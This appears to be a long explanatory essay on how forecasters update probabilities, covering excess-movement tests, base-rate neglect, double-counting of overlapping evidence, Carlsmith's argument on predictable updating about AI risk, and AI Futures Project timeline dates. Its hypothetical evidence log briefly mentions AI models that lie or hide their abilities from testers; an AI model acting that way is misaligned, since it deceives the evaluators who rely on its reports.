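The tournament volunteers' ratio of 1.20 measures how far their beliefs moved, but not what went wrong in their reasoning. To connect the two, Augenblick and Rabin use a simple model of someone who gives the wrong weight to their earlier belief or to new evidence:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β.

A rational forecaster has α = 1 and β = 1, and so multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is Bayes' rule. A β above 1 is overreaction and a β below 1 is underreaction. An α below 1 is base-rate neglect, because it pulls the old odds towards 1:1 before the new evidence is counted. An α above 1 is a form of confirmation bias, in which people treat their existing belief as further evidence for itself.

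Suppose a forecaster correctly starts at 20% and receives a signal that is right four times in five. The signal's likelihood ratio is 4 if it points to the event and 1/4 if it points against the event.

| Forecaster | After a signal for | After a signal against | Expected excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 50% | 5.9% | 0 |
| Overreaction (β = 2) | 80% | 1.5% | +0.040 |
| Underreaction (β = 1/2) | 33% | 11% | −0.011 |
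| Base-rate neglect (α = 1/2) | 67% | 11% | +0.053 |
| Confirmation bias (α = 2) | 20% | 1.5% | −0.075 |

Overreaction pushes the average forecast towards 50%, even though it exaggerates signals both for and against the event. The exaggeration adds 30 points to the forecast after a signal for the event but subtracts only about 4 after a signal against it, so the average forecast ends up above 20% even though the signals are fair.

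Augenblick and Rabin simulated these biases over a longer record. They used the same 50% starting point and the same twenty signals as in their simulation of noisy reports, and let only one exponent differ from 1 at a time.

| Value of the exponent | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized excess movement, α varies | 2.44 | 1.66 | 1.14 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
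| Normalized excess movement, β varies | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.27 |

In this simulation β and the normalized figure happen to be almost equal. Base-rate neglect has a far larger effect, and with α = 0.75 the figure would grow without limit if the forecasters kept receiving signals before the outcome. This is because each new signal reduces the weight of all the earlier ones, so the belief depends mostly on the last few signals and never settles (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019, *Base-Rate Neglect*).

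An experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky illustrates the bias. They asked people whether the man in a short description was an engineer or a lawyer. One group heard that 30 of the 100 people described were engineers, and another group heard that 70 were. Whatever the description suggested, the second group's odds that the man was an engineer should have been about 5.4 times the first group's. Over five descriptions, the groups' average answers were 50% and 55%, so the second group's odds were only 1.2 times as high. In the model, that corresponds to an α of roughly 0.1.

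A forecaster with this bias can become more worried without learning anything. If Nora's forecast is 10% and her α is 0.75, an uninformative news item raises her forecast to 16%, and a second raises it to 23%. Even a mildly reassuring item, with a likelihood ratio of 0.8, would raise it from 10% to 13%.

Confirmation bias has a modest effect in the table because the forecaster moves too little while the signals arrive, but sometimes becomes nearly certain of the wrong answer, and the very large step when the outcome is revealed offsets the earlier shortfall. The size of the excess is a poor guide to how serious the mistake is. Augenblick and Rabin calculate each forecaster's expected loss from betting against a rational opponent at every step, on a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and is priced halfway between their two probabilities. The expected loss is 0.13 with β = 1.25 and 0.55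 with α = 1.25, even though the normalized figure for α, 0.90, is closer to 1.

### Counting an item several times on arrival

Someone who counts an item k times as soon as it arrives multiplies their odds by its likelihood ratio k times, which is the same as multiplying them once by the ratio to the power k. In the model, this is overreaction with β = k. Nora, for example, updated three times on the virus benchmark paper, so her β for it was 3.

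The exponent β doesn't have to be a whole number. Suppose her colleague's change of mind deserved a ratio of 1.2 and she gave it 3. The paper and the colleague together justified a ratio of 3 × 1.2 = 3.6, but she used 3 × 3 = 9, so her β was about 1.7.

A person's β also changes with the strength of the evidence. In the card experiments by Augenblick and colleagues, it was above 1 for weak signals and below 1 for strong ones. People who update this way will reach different beliefs depending on how the evidence is divided. An accident report published in five small instalments may alarm readers more than the same report published all at once, even if they count each instalment only once.

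Repetition can also make up for underreaction. If Nora counts an item with a likelihood ratio of 3 twice, each time at half its proper weight (β = 1/2), she multiplies her odds by √3 × √3 = 3 in total and arrives at the right forecast.

### Counting it again later

Repeated counting looks different in the record when the evidence returns after some time. Take a forecaster who starts at 50% and receives a single signal that is right three times in four. It favours the event, so the forecaster correctly moves to 75%. A month later the same information comes back in another form. The forecaster multiplies by 3 again and moves to 90%. (If the signal had pointed the other way, the stream would be 50%, 25%, 10%, with the same movement and uncertainty.)

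Movement is 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.085. Uncertainty has fallen by 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09. Excess movement is therefore −0.075, so the forecaster seems to have moved only about half as much as they should.

A rational forecaster who received two independent signals would often produce the same stream of forecasts. In an example by Augenblick and Rabin, the two signals agree five times in eight, and each time the excess is −0.075. In the other three cases, the second signal contradicts the first, the forecast returns to 50%, and the excess is +0.125. The average excess over all eight cases is zero. But a repeated item always agrees with the original, so a forecaster who counts it twice never makes the reversals that would bring the average back to zero.

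The mistake catches up with the forecaster when the outcome is known. They are at 90%, but the event happens only 75% of the time. If it happens, the last step adds 0.1² = 0.01, and if it doesn't, the last step adds 0.9² = 0.81. The expected total is

0.085 + 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.295,

compared with the 0.25 that a rational forecaster should expect. Normalized excess movement is 1.18. Three times out of four, however, the total is only 0.095, and the double counting goes unnoticed.

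Each further repetition has less effect than the last because the forecast is already near 100%. No matter how many times the same signal returns and the forecaster counts it, expected movement with the outcome never exceeds 0.34.

### The same mistake from 10%

Most people who publish probabilities of AI catastrophe start below 50%, where the result is different. Suppose the forecaster starts at 10% and counts the same kind of signal twice. There is a 30% chance that the signal points to the event, in which case the stream is 10%, 25%, 50%. Otherwise it is 10%, 3.6%, 1.2%.

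Before the outcome, average movement is about 0.029 and the average fall in uncertainty is about 0.007, an excess of 0.022. Counting an alarming signal again moves the forecast 25 points towards 50%, while counting a reassuring one again moves it only about two points further from 50%. When the outcome is included, expected movement is 0.128 instead of 0.09.

The alarming stream is the same one Nora produced after two genuine reports about lying models, with the same excess of 0.245 before the outcome. But a rational forecaster who receives two independent signals of this kind would follow this path about 11% of the time, while someone who counts one signal twice would follow it 30% of the time. When the path appears, the event happens in a quarter of cases for the forecaster who double-counts, compared with half for the rational one.

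The forecaster who goes from 75% to 90% and the one who goes from 25% to 50% have both only counted an old signal again. In the model, the first has squared their odds with no new evidence, which is confirmation bias with α = 2. The second has replaced odds of 1 to 3 with even odds, which looks like total base-rate neglect, with α = 0.

Timing matters as well as the starting point:

| Start | When the forecaster counts the signal | Expected movement with the outcome | Correct amount | Normalized |
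|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Twice on arrival | 0.370 | 0.25 | 1.48 |
| 50% | On arrival and again later | 0.295 | 0.25 | 1.18 |
| 10% | Twice on arrival | 0.153 | 0.09 | 1.70 |
| 10% | On arrival and again later | 0.128 | 0.09 | 1.43 |

The final belief is the same whether the forecaster counts the signal twice in one update or over two, and so is the expected size of the last step, from that belief to the outcome. But a single jump from 50% to 90% adds 0.16 of movement, while two smaller steps to 90% add 0.085 in total. In any of these cases, the expected total is far below the cutoffs for a single stream.

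### Twice the square of the mistake

These figures follow a general rule. Suppose the forecaster's probability p is correct given everything they know. They then change it by e, to q = p + e, without new evidence, and the next thing they learn is the outcome.

The mistaken step adds e² to movement. The outcome is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the expected square of the last step is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + e².

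Without the mistake, the expected squared movement when the question resolves would have been p(1 − p). The mistake therefore adds e² when the forecaster makes it and, on average, another e² when the question resolves, for a total of 2e². If the size of the mistake varies, the expected addition is twice the average of e². Counting the signal again moved the forecaster from 75% to 90%, a mistake of 15 points, which adds 2 × 0.15² = 0.045. This is exactly the excess of 0.295 over 0.25. A mistake of 20 points would add 0.08.

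The one-step formula for excess movement, (2p − 1)(p − q), shows how much of this excess appears before the outcome. The mistaken step contributes (1 − 2p)e, which is positive for a move towards 50% and negative for a move away from it. The last step then brings the expected total to 2e². This is why the forecaster who went from 75% to 90% showed a deficit at first, while the one who went from 25% to 50% showed an excess immediately.

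If the mistake happens in the same step as a correct response to new evidence, the rule needs another term, and the excess is 2e² + 2ec, where e is the mistake and c is the correct change. The jump from 50% straight to 90% combines a correct change of 25 points with a mistake of 15, so the excess is 0.045 + 0.075 = 0.12. The extra term is positive when the mistake is in the same direction as the correct change, as in overreaction. In underreaction it is negative and usually larger than the first term, which makes the excess negative.

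Random noise follows the same rule. If a forecaster publishes a number with a random error whose standard deviation is 20 points, and the outcome comes next, the error adds 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 to the total on average, which agrees with Augenblick and Rabin's result for noisy reports. A 20-point mistake from repeated counting adds the same amount, so the cause can't be identified from the total alone. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, a β of about 1.2 or an α a little below 0.95 would also produce roughly the ratio of 1.18 that double counting gave starting from 50%. Telling these causes apart takes other information, such as when each change happened and what prompted it.

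The rule applies when the outcome comes directly after the mistake, or when the forecaster notices the mistake and goes back to p. If more evidence arrives before the outcome, the expected total can change substantially. Suppose the forecaster who wrongly reached 90% gets one more signal that is right three times in four, counts it once, and then learns the outcome. The expected total falls from 0.295 to 0.272. If a very long series of weak signals, each counted once, settles the question instead, the expected total is 0.215, below the correct 0.25.

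This happens because, if the event doesn't happen, the forecast falls from 90% in many small steps instead of one drop, and the squares of those steps add up to about 0.33 on average instead of 0.81. If the event does happen, movement from 90% averages about 0.063 instead of 0.01, but that makes up for only part of the difference. So someone who counts evidence twice early on and then updates correctly for years can show too little movement even in a finished record. Excess movement is more dependable for a forecaster who starts well below 50%. From 10%, the same gradual evidence gives an expected total of about 0.118, still above 0.09.

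### Evidence from overlapping sources

In experiments, Enke and Zimmermann found that many people double-count overlapping sources. For similar evidence, *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) also cites experiments that Eyster and Weizsäcker published in 2010 and Rubinstein and Salant in 2016.

The overlap could also come from an AI system. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who combines their own information with an AI's answer and treats the two as independent. When the two overlap, the AI's answer adds less new information, and the person counts the shared part twice. Nora would face both problems if she asked a chatbot for its probability of catastrophe and it relied on the essays she had already read.

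In the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, where nobody allows for repetition, people's opinions on many separate issues also end up along a single left–right line. Repetition can build up fast even between two people. Suppose Nora and a colleague both start at 10%, and each has independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. After they share it, both should be at 50%. If they meet again and each treats the other's whole case as new evidence, their combined ratio goes from 9 to 81, and both reach 90%, though neither has learned anything since the first meeting.

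### News that brings back old news

A forecaster can also encounter old evidence again by remembering it. *Associative Memory and Belief Formation* (Enke, Schwerter and Zimmermann, 2022) tested whether news affects beliefs more when it reminds people of similar past news.

The researchers asked 100 participants to judge 14 imaginary companies, each equally likely to be good or bad. For each company, participants saw up to four news items, each right 65% of the time, and then gave the probability that the company was good. After going through all the companies, they spent eight minutes on an unrelated typing task. They then saw one more item about each company and gave a new probability, which was supposed to reflect all the news they had seen. The researchers paid them according to accuracy.

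Every item came with a picture and a short story, such as an advertising campaign with a celebrity. For half of the companies, all the good news came with one story and all the bad news with another. For the other half, every item had its own story. According to the instructions, the stories carried no extra information, and three items with the same story counted for as much as three with different ones.

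When at least one earlier item matched the final one, participants reacted over 80% more strongly to the final item if its story was familiar. The reaction grew with the number of matching items. When no earlier items matched, participants reacted the same way to both groups of companies.

To check whether memory was responsible, Enke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 70 other people and asked them how many good and bad items they remembered. A familiar story helped them remember earlier items that agreed with the latest news, but had no clear effect on their memory of items that disagreed.

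The participants had forgotten some of the old news and had to rebuild their beliefs from what they could recall, which isn't quite repeated counting. In the researchers' model, participants count each remembered item once, but the latest news mostly reminds them of items that agree with it. Nora, by contrast, can look up her forecast from last January, which already includes the old evidence. If she starts from that number and also lets a new report of a lying model remind her of earlier ones, she counts the earlier ones again. The experiment makes the reminding plausible, but it didn't test people who had their previous forecast in front of them.

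People can also underreact to news that reminds them of earlier, opposite news. In an earlier version of the experiment, Enke and colleagues paired good news with stories that had previously accompanied bad news. Participants underreacted to the good news because its story reminded them of the bad. A forecaster who associates a company with past accidents might likewise underreact to a reassuring safety report from it.

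In a further experiment, 240 people in groups of three bet on whether the companies were good. They could keep their money if they didn't trust their own judgment, which might have reduced the influence of those with the most distorted beliefs. But market prices still reacted about twice as strongly to the final item when the stories were familiar, an effect as large as in individual beliefs. The Betfair prices suggested that a market may reduce its traders' excess movement, but these small markets did not reduce it when the same news reminded everyone of the same past.

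## Separating repeated counting from other causes

When a forecast climbs year after year, readers who distrust the forecaster's record often ask why the forecaster didn't see the next rise coming. In a Facebook post, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained about "watching others slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" when a slightly better reasoner would have jumped ahead six years earlier. After that jump, he wrote, the better reasoner's beliefs would follow a random walk.

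The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more careful version of the complaint in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, written soon after GPT-4's release. He had seen people become much more worried when a better model came out, and he argues that anyone who can foresee such worry should feel it now. He imagines someone who gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the probability of AI doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their forecast today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But the future model feels abstract, so they guess that seeing a scary smart GPT-6 would raise their forecast only to 20%, and today they say 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%. When GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, as they expected, they jump to 50%.

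Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he gave a 5% probability of doom by 2070 and a 65% probability that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Together these implied that he would be only about 8% worried once such AI existed. On reflection he expected to be far more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his forecast. (He makes an exception for fears that a person knows to be exaggerated. Someone with a flying phobia shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash today because they know they will panic on the plane.)

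In a published record, this mistake looks like a large rise in the forecast after unsurprising news. The rise corrects an earlier forecast that was too low, but a critic could easily mistake it for overreaction or repeated counting.

### Steady updates in one direction

The martingale property means that a forecaster's expected change in belief is zero, but one direction can still be more likely than the other. Carlsmith makes this point and says Yudkowsky certainly knows it. Lewis (2023) replies to Yudkowsky at length on it in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. A rational forecast behaves like a symmetric random walk only in special cases, such as when it is close to 50%. Otherwise the spread of possible future beliefs is usually skewed. In Lewis's example, a forecaster in January 2022 gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election. Good news for Macron might raise the forecast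 to 63%, and bad news might lower it to 54%. These figures average 60% if good news has a two-in-three chance, so a rise is twice as likely as a fall.

A deadline makes the skew stronger. A commenter on *Is Metaculus slow to update* imagines someone who rolls a ten-sided die once a day for ten days, and a market on whether a 0 will come up. The chance starts at 65%. If no 0 appears, it falls to 61%, 57%, 52%, 47%, 41%, 34%, 27%, 19%, 10% and 0%. Each day until a 0 appears, there is a 90% chance that the forecast will fall. The average forecast after each roll still equals the forecast before it, since 0.9 × 61.3% + 0.1 × 100% = 65.1% on the first day. The same numbers would apply to a forecaster who thought that a catastrophe had a 10% chance of arriving in each of the next ten years, if it had not arrived already.

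All ten falls happen 35% of the time. Their total movement is about 0.046 and the starting uncertainty was 0.227, so the excess is −0.18. The steadiest possible record therefore has too little movement, and a critic looking for excess movement would find none.

Forecasts of danger can also rise predictably. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their probability of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign saying so a mile downstream. They should therefore expect an 80% chance of passing no sign, which would raise their probability of death to 10%. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to arrive, and would probably be safe if it did, is in a similar position.

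Carlsmith treats such cases as exceptions. He thinks people should generally expect new evidence to move them towards the truth, so a sceptic about AI risk who keeps getting more worried has a warning sign. One commenter on his essay disagrees, arguing that if the waterfall is at the very end of the river, every quiet mile makes the traveller feel safer and moves them further from the truth.

The size of the whole change is a better guide than its direction. Carlsmith notes that a rational forecaster can never assign more than a 50% chance to their probability doubling, or more than 10% to its growing tenfold. In general, the chance that a probability ever rises from p to q is at most p/q. The same rule applies to the probability that the event won't happen, so the chance of a fall from p to q is at most (1 − p)/(1 − q).

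| Run of updates | Largest chance for a rational forecaster |
|---|---|
| 1% up to 20% | 5% |
| 10% up to 35% | 29% |
| 60% up to 90% | 67% |
| 65% down to 0% | 35% |
| 10% down to 2% | 92% |

The number of steps doesn't matter. At most one in twenty rational forecasters who start at 1% would ever reach 20%, whether in one step or twenty. A fall from 10% to 2% is no evidence of anything, even if it takes many steps. He et al. also found that direction alone was a poor statistic when they designed their test for language models, because an analysis that ignored the size of each change gave results that looked random.

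Other people's forecasts repeatedly moving towards one person's earlier forecasts is also weak evidence that the person was more accurate. Lewis imagines ten questions on which a well-calibrated crowd says 90% and one person says 99%. Nine of the events happen, so the crowd moves in that person's direction on nine of the ten questions. The person seems to have been ahead of the crowd, but their average Brier score is worse, at 0.098 against the crowd's 0.090.

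### What each cause would look like

Even when a run is improbable enough to need an explanation, repeated counting is only one candidate.

| Cause | When the forecast moves | What tends to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Counting evidence again later | Old evidence returns, and the forecast moves the same way as before | A correction, once the forecaster notices or learns more |
| Slow updating | Well after the evidence arrived | No correction |
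| Overreaction | A new item arrives, and the forecast moves too far at once | A partial reversal |
| Base-rate neglect | Any news arrives, even irrelevant news | The forecast follows the next item instead |
| Noise | Nothing has happened | A reversal in the next statement |

Slow updating is the cause most easily confused with repeated counting. Suppose two forecasters at 50% read a report with a likelihood ratio of 3, which justifies 75%. The first takes in half of the report's force each month and goes to 63%, then 75%. The second counts the report twice and goes to 75%, then 90%. Both move twice in the same direction on one piece of evidence, but only the second forecaster's move to 90% is a mistake. Their later records will differ on average, because the forecaster at 90% will tend to move back toward 75%. Lewis suggests checking for slow updating by seeing whether a forecaster's later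 forecasts on each question are more underconfident than their first ones, but this requires many resolved questions.

Base-rate neglect is easier to recognise because it can move a forecast in the opposite direction to the news, which counting an item twice would not do. For example, the mildly reassuring item raised Nora's forecast. Benjamin and colleagues point out that a person may become less sure of something after evidence that supports it.

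Augenblick and Rabin also compare biased forecasters with a rational person who sees the same evidence. In their model, people who overreact move their beliefs more than the rational person and become more certain. People with base-rate neglect also move their beliefs more, but become less certain in the long run. This comparison could separate the two causes, but a critic would have to know what the rational person would have believed, and can't learn that from the published numbers.

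### Nordhaus's test

Economists have a test that looks directly for moves that follow one another in the same direction. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster made it. Past forecasts are part of that information. So if someone repeatedly revises a forecast of one fixed event, such as a country's growth in a given year, each revision should be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A critic can check this by fitting a line,

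latest revision = b × previous revision + constant,

and asking whether b is zero. Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 of 51 tests showed a positive correlation. A forecaster who had just raised a number tended to raise it again.

Slow updating, counting the same evidence again later, and deliberate caution would each produce a positive correlation between successive revisions. Christiano described this kind of caution, in which a forecaster lowers a number five points at a time to avoid looking fickle. The test shows that revisions are predictable, but it can't identify which of these habits is responsible. Noise and overreaction that the forecaster soon corrects both produce a negative correlation.

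The correlation between neighbouring revisions is close to meaningless for a single short record. Nora's revisions were +20, −15 and +20 points, which give only two pairs. A line always passes through two points, so her correlation is exactly −1. In the die example, each fall is about 1.11 times as large as the one before, so a flawless forecaster who saw no 0 would have a correlation of exactly +1. Even with well-behaved data, a correlation of 0.3 becomes statistically significant only with about 43 pairs, which would take Nora 45 Januaries. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* used about 1,200 revisions from four major forecasters and their consensus.

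Ordinary correlation tests are also unreliable for probabilities because they assume that changes are about equally variable throughout, whereas a forecast near 0% or 100% usually changes very little. Augenblick and Rabin simulated sets of 100 streams from rational forecasters and found that a simple correlation test wrongly rejected 67% of the sets. Two standard tests that use changes from further back wrongly rejected all of them.

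If a forecaster has answered several questions, a critic can pool the revisions across them. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, proposes this for cases with only a few forecasts per event. *Is Metaculus slow to update* applied it to the combined forecasts of the site's users on about a thousand yes-or-no questions. On most of them, a rise one day tended to precede a fall the next. The author attributes this to noise, because the pattern was weaker on questions with more forecasts. The busiest questions had a slight positive correlation between successive changes, perhaps 0.1, though the author was not fully convinced it was real.

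### Changes of mind without news

Carlsmith raised his 5% after thinking again about what the number implied, not because of something that happened in the world. Nora's forecast might change in the same way if she heard a new argument, found a mistake in her arithmetic or thought of a new route to catastrophe.

There is a good case that the martingale property doesn't apply to such changes. The proof divides the futures Nora considers possible into groups, according to what she might learn. It assumes that her list of possibilities is complete and that she has already worked out what each piece of evidence would imply. Unlike an ideal reasoner, Nora doesn't meet these conditions, so an argument can surprise her. If she had never imagined governments voluntarily handing control to AI systems, she had no probability for it and no view of how it would change her forecast, so her earlier forecast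 wasn't an average that included futures in which she thought of it.

Carlsmith illustrates the point with someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. They say one in 10⁵⁰, and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. A rational forecaster would have given that rise a chance of at most one in ten billion. But Carlsmith thinks it would be silly to accuse the person of irrational updating, because they never had a worked-out set of beliefs about what they might think next. He says much the same of his own revision. By the rule, he should have given it less than a 50% chance in 2021. Perhaps worrying evidence justified it, or perhaps he was "just wrong", in which case he thinks it best to say "oops" and move to the better number at once.

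But Nora can have a view about the average effect of thinking without knowing what she will think of. Lewis treats careful thought much like new evidence, since either should make later forecasts more accurate. If Nora expects another week of reading arguments to raise her forecast by five points on average, she has a reason to raise it today. Otherwise she could agree to bets that she will regret. Carlsmith imagines a forecaster who guesses that seeing a scary GPT-6 would move their probability of doom to 20%. This forecaster would agree in advance that, if the model appears, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if doom occurs. When the model appears, their probability is 50%, so they think the ticket is worth $50.

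She can also leave room for routes to catastrophe that she hasn't thought of. Suppose her 10% consists of 7% for routes she can name and 3% for all others. If she then thinks of a new route and gives it 2%, she can usually take those two points from the 3%, and her total stays at 10%. Sometimes a discovery should raise the total because it suggests there are more routes than she had supposed, and a search that finds nothing should lower it. If her total rises by the full amount every time she thinks of a new route, she has left no room for unknown ones.

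This reply seems right about habits but too strict about single changes. One reconsideration in one record is weak evidence of a fault, whichever direction it goes. But a forecaster whose reconsiderations have gone the same way six times should have started to expect that direction.

The movement test does not account for any of this. Suppose Nora counts the virus benchmark three times, reaches 75%, then notices her mistake and returns to 25%. The correction adds 0.25 to her excess movement, more than all her mistaken updates combined. A critic should still count it, because the record contained a serious error, but should not criticise her for correcting that error.

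Some volatility may come from memory. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how AI will go well, and on others he finds the case for doom oddly specific. Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of their evidence in mind at once, so their answers depend on which part they are thinking of. The resulting changes will look like noise if Nora works out her number afresh each time, but they become repeated counting if she adjusts her last published number.

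### An evidence log

The published numbers alone will rarely be enough to separate these causes, but notes made at the time might be. Each time Nora changes her forecast, she can write down the date, what prompted the change, where she learned of it and the likelihood ratio she assigns to it. She should choose the ratio before she calculates the new forecast, or she may pick one that justifies the number she already wanted. She should also mark changes that came from further thinking rather than new information.

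Next, she traces each item back to where it came from. A newspaper story may rest on a company's press release, and the press release on one experiment. When two items share an origin, she asks how probable the later one was given that she already knew the earlier one. Here is a log that starts from 10%:

| Item | Origin | Ratio she used | Forecast | Ratio given earlier items | Corrected forecast |
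|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A testing institute reports that a model hid its abilities | Institute's tests | 2 | 18% | 2 | 18% |
| A researcher explains on a podcast why they are now more worried | Institute's tests | 2 | 31% | 1.2 | 21% |
| A company's new method catches deception planted in a model | Company's trial | 0.5 | 18% | 0.5 | 12% |

Because the researcher was reacting to the institute's report, Nora decides on reflection that the researcher's opinion adds a ratio of only 1.2. This lowers her forecast from 18% to 12% and her excess movement from 0.097 to 0.030. About two thirds of the excess movement therefore came from counting the report again through the podcast, and the rest would have been there without that mistake.

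The fall from 31% to 18% was a reasonable response to good news, and the final number still includes the repeated counting. Without the log, a critic would see only 10%, 18%, 31% and 18%, and could mistake the fall for noise or the correction of an overreaction.

Nora can then check her forecast by asking what she would believe if the institute had never run its tests. The podcast would disappear too, leaving only the company's trial, and her forecast would be 5.3%. Going from 5.3% to 18% multiplies the odds by 4, but she gave the institute's finding a ratio of only 2, and the podcast justified only another 1.2, for a total of 2.4. She has to remove everything that came from the tests at once. If she removed only the report or only the podcast, her forecast would be 10%, and the item she removed would look like ordinary evidence with a ratio of 2.

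Nora may do this check badly on her own because it is hard to imagine not knowing something. She could ask colleagues who haven't followed the story to make a forecast from the log, some with the podcast and some without it. She could also give a language model the same task in separate conversations. Either way, she needs enough answers to distinguish the podcast's effect from ordinary variation.

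The log also helps identify the other causes. If Nora records a ratio of 0.8 and her forecast rises, base-rate neglect is a likely explanation. If her forecast changes and the log has no entry, the change is probably noise or reasoning she didn't record. Overreaction is harder to find, because someone has to judge whether a recorded ratio, such as 2, was too high.

Finally, before expected news arrives, Nora can state how far each possible result would move her forecast, as Carlsmith did with GPT-6. Suppose her forecast is 12% and the institute is about to test a new model. She thinks there is an 80% chance that this model will hide its abilities too, which would raise her forecast to 14%. At first she writes that the other result would leave it at 12%. Her expected forecast after the test is then 13.6%, which is inconsistent with her current 12%. If she keeps the 14%, the good result has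 to lower her forecast to 4%, since 0.8 × 14% + 0.2 × 4% = 12%. If 4% seems absurdly low to her, she should raise her forecast now or expect a smaller rise from the bad result.

Suppose the model does hide its abilities. If Nora goes straight to 25%, either she has overreacted or her 14% was a poor prediction of her own reaction. If she goes to 14% as planned and then drifts up to 25% while newspapers and colleagues discuss the same result, repeated counting is the best explanation. Few public forecasters record such predictions, so a critic will usually have to ask for them before the news arrives.

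### A panel that repeats its questions

Comparing the forecaster with other people who saw the same news can also help. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). In the summer of 2025, it asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is comparable to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans. The panel answered the question again in April and May 2026, as the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes.

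Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one level.

These records avoid several problems with interviews and essays. The question and the deadline stayed the same, and the institute chose when to ask, so nobody answered only when they felt alarmed. If Nora had answered both times and moved up by two levels, a critic would know that most of the panel had moved much less over the same nine months of news. She might have had better information, but the critic would have a good reason to ask what she was responding to.

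Each person answered only twice, which gives one revision per person, too few to apply Nordhaus's test to any of them yet. An average level also isn't a probability, so a critic who wanted to measure excess movement would need each person's probabilities for all the levels on both dates. The critic could then treat each level as a bin. Pooling the panel helps less than one might expect from its size, because everyone responds to the same news.

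Some of the panel's questions also ask what the panellists will think. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, which is a different event from its actually existing. The institute had trouble with this distinction in an earlier report, which presented 23% as the probability of a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. According to an exchange under *Introducing LEAP*, it reworded the result after criticism to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose that scenario. A critic who wants to compare Nora's forecasts with the panel's has to ask her the question in the panel's words.

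A later survey came closer to Nora's subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* mentions that the previous round had asked about global catastrophes caused by AI. If the panel answers those questions again with the wording unchanged, critics can see how much a large group of informed people changed their minds about catastrophe while Nora was changing hers.

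## A worked case: the AI Futures Project's published dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has a forecasting record that is nearly as easy to test as Nora's. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a future in which AI companies automate coding early in 2027 and soon afterwards build AI far better than humans at everything. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, has since published new forecast dates every few months for Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. Both see the same news and use the same computer model with different settings, so Lifland's record helps to show how much of the change in Kokotajlo's dates the news alone might explain.

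Their dates refer to several milestones, most of which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines:

- An Automated Coder is so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
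- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) can match or beat the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. When the project plots dates for "AGI", artificial general intelligence, it means this.

In April 2025 the project's main milestone was a "superhuman coder", which is somewhat more capable than an Automated Coder. Lifland's median for it was 2030. Because the milestones differ, a critic can't use that date as the start of Lifland's Automated Coder record.

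### Which dates belong together

Some newspapers made a similar mistake with Kokotajlo. He and his co-authors had considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. *Introducing AI 2027* compared the scenario to an "80th percentile fast" case. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that the timing had matched Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but that the median had moved later by the time they published. The Guardian, the Independent and others later compared 2027 with the output of the project's new model, which made the delay look longer than it was. Some also mistook Lifland's settings, the default on the model's website, for Kokotajlo's. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

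In 2026 the dates moved closer again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought both men's medians forward by about a year and a half. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described their timelines as only slightly shorter, though Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved forward by about another seven months. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

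| Milestone | Published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED-AI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| TED-AI | July 2025 | – | 2033 |
| TED-AI | August 2025 | End of 2029 | – |
| TED-AI | November 2025 | "Around 2030" | 2035 |
| TED-AI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| TED-AI | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| Automated Coder | Winter 2025–26 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
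| Automated Coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
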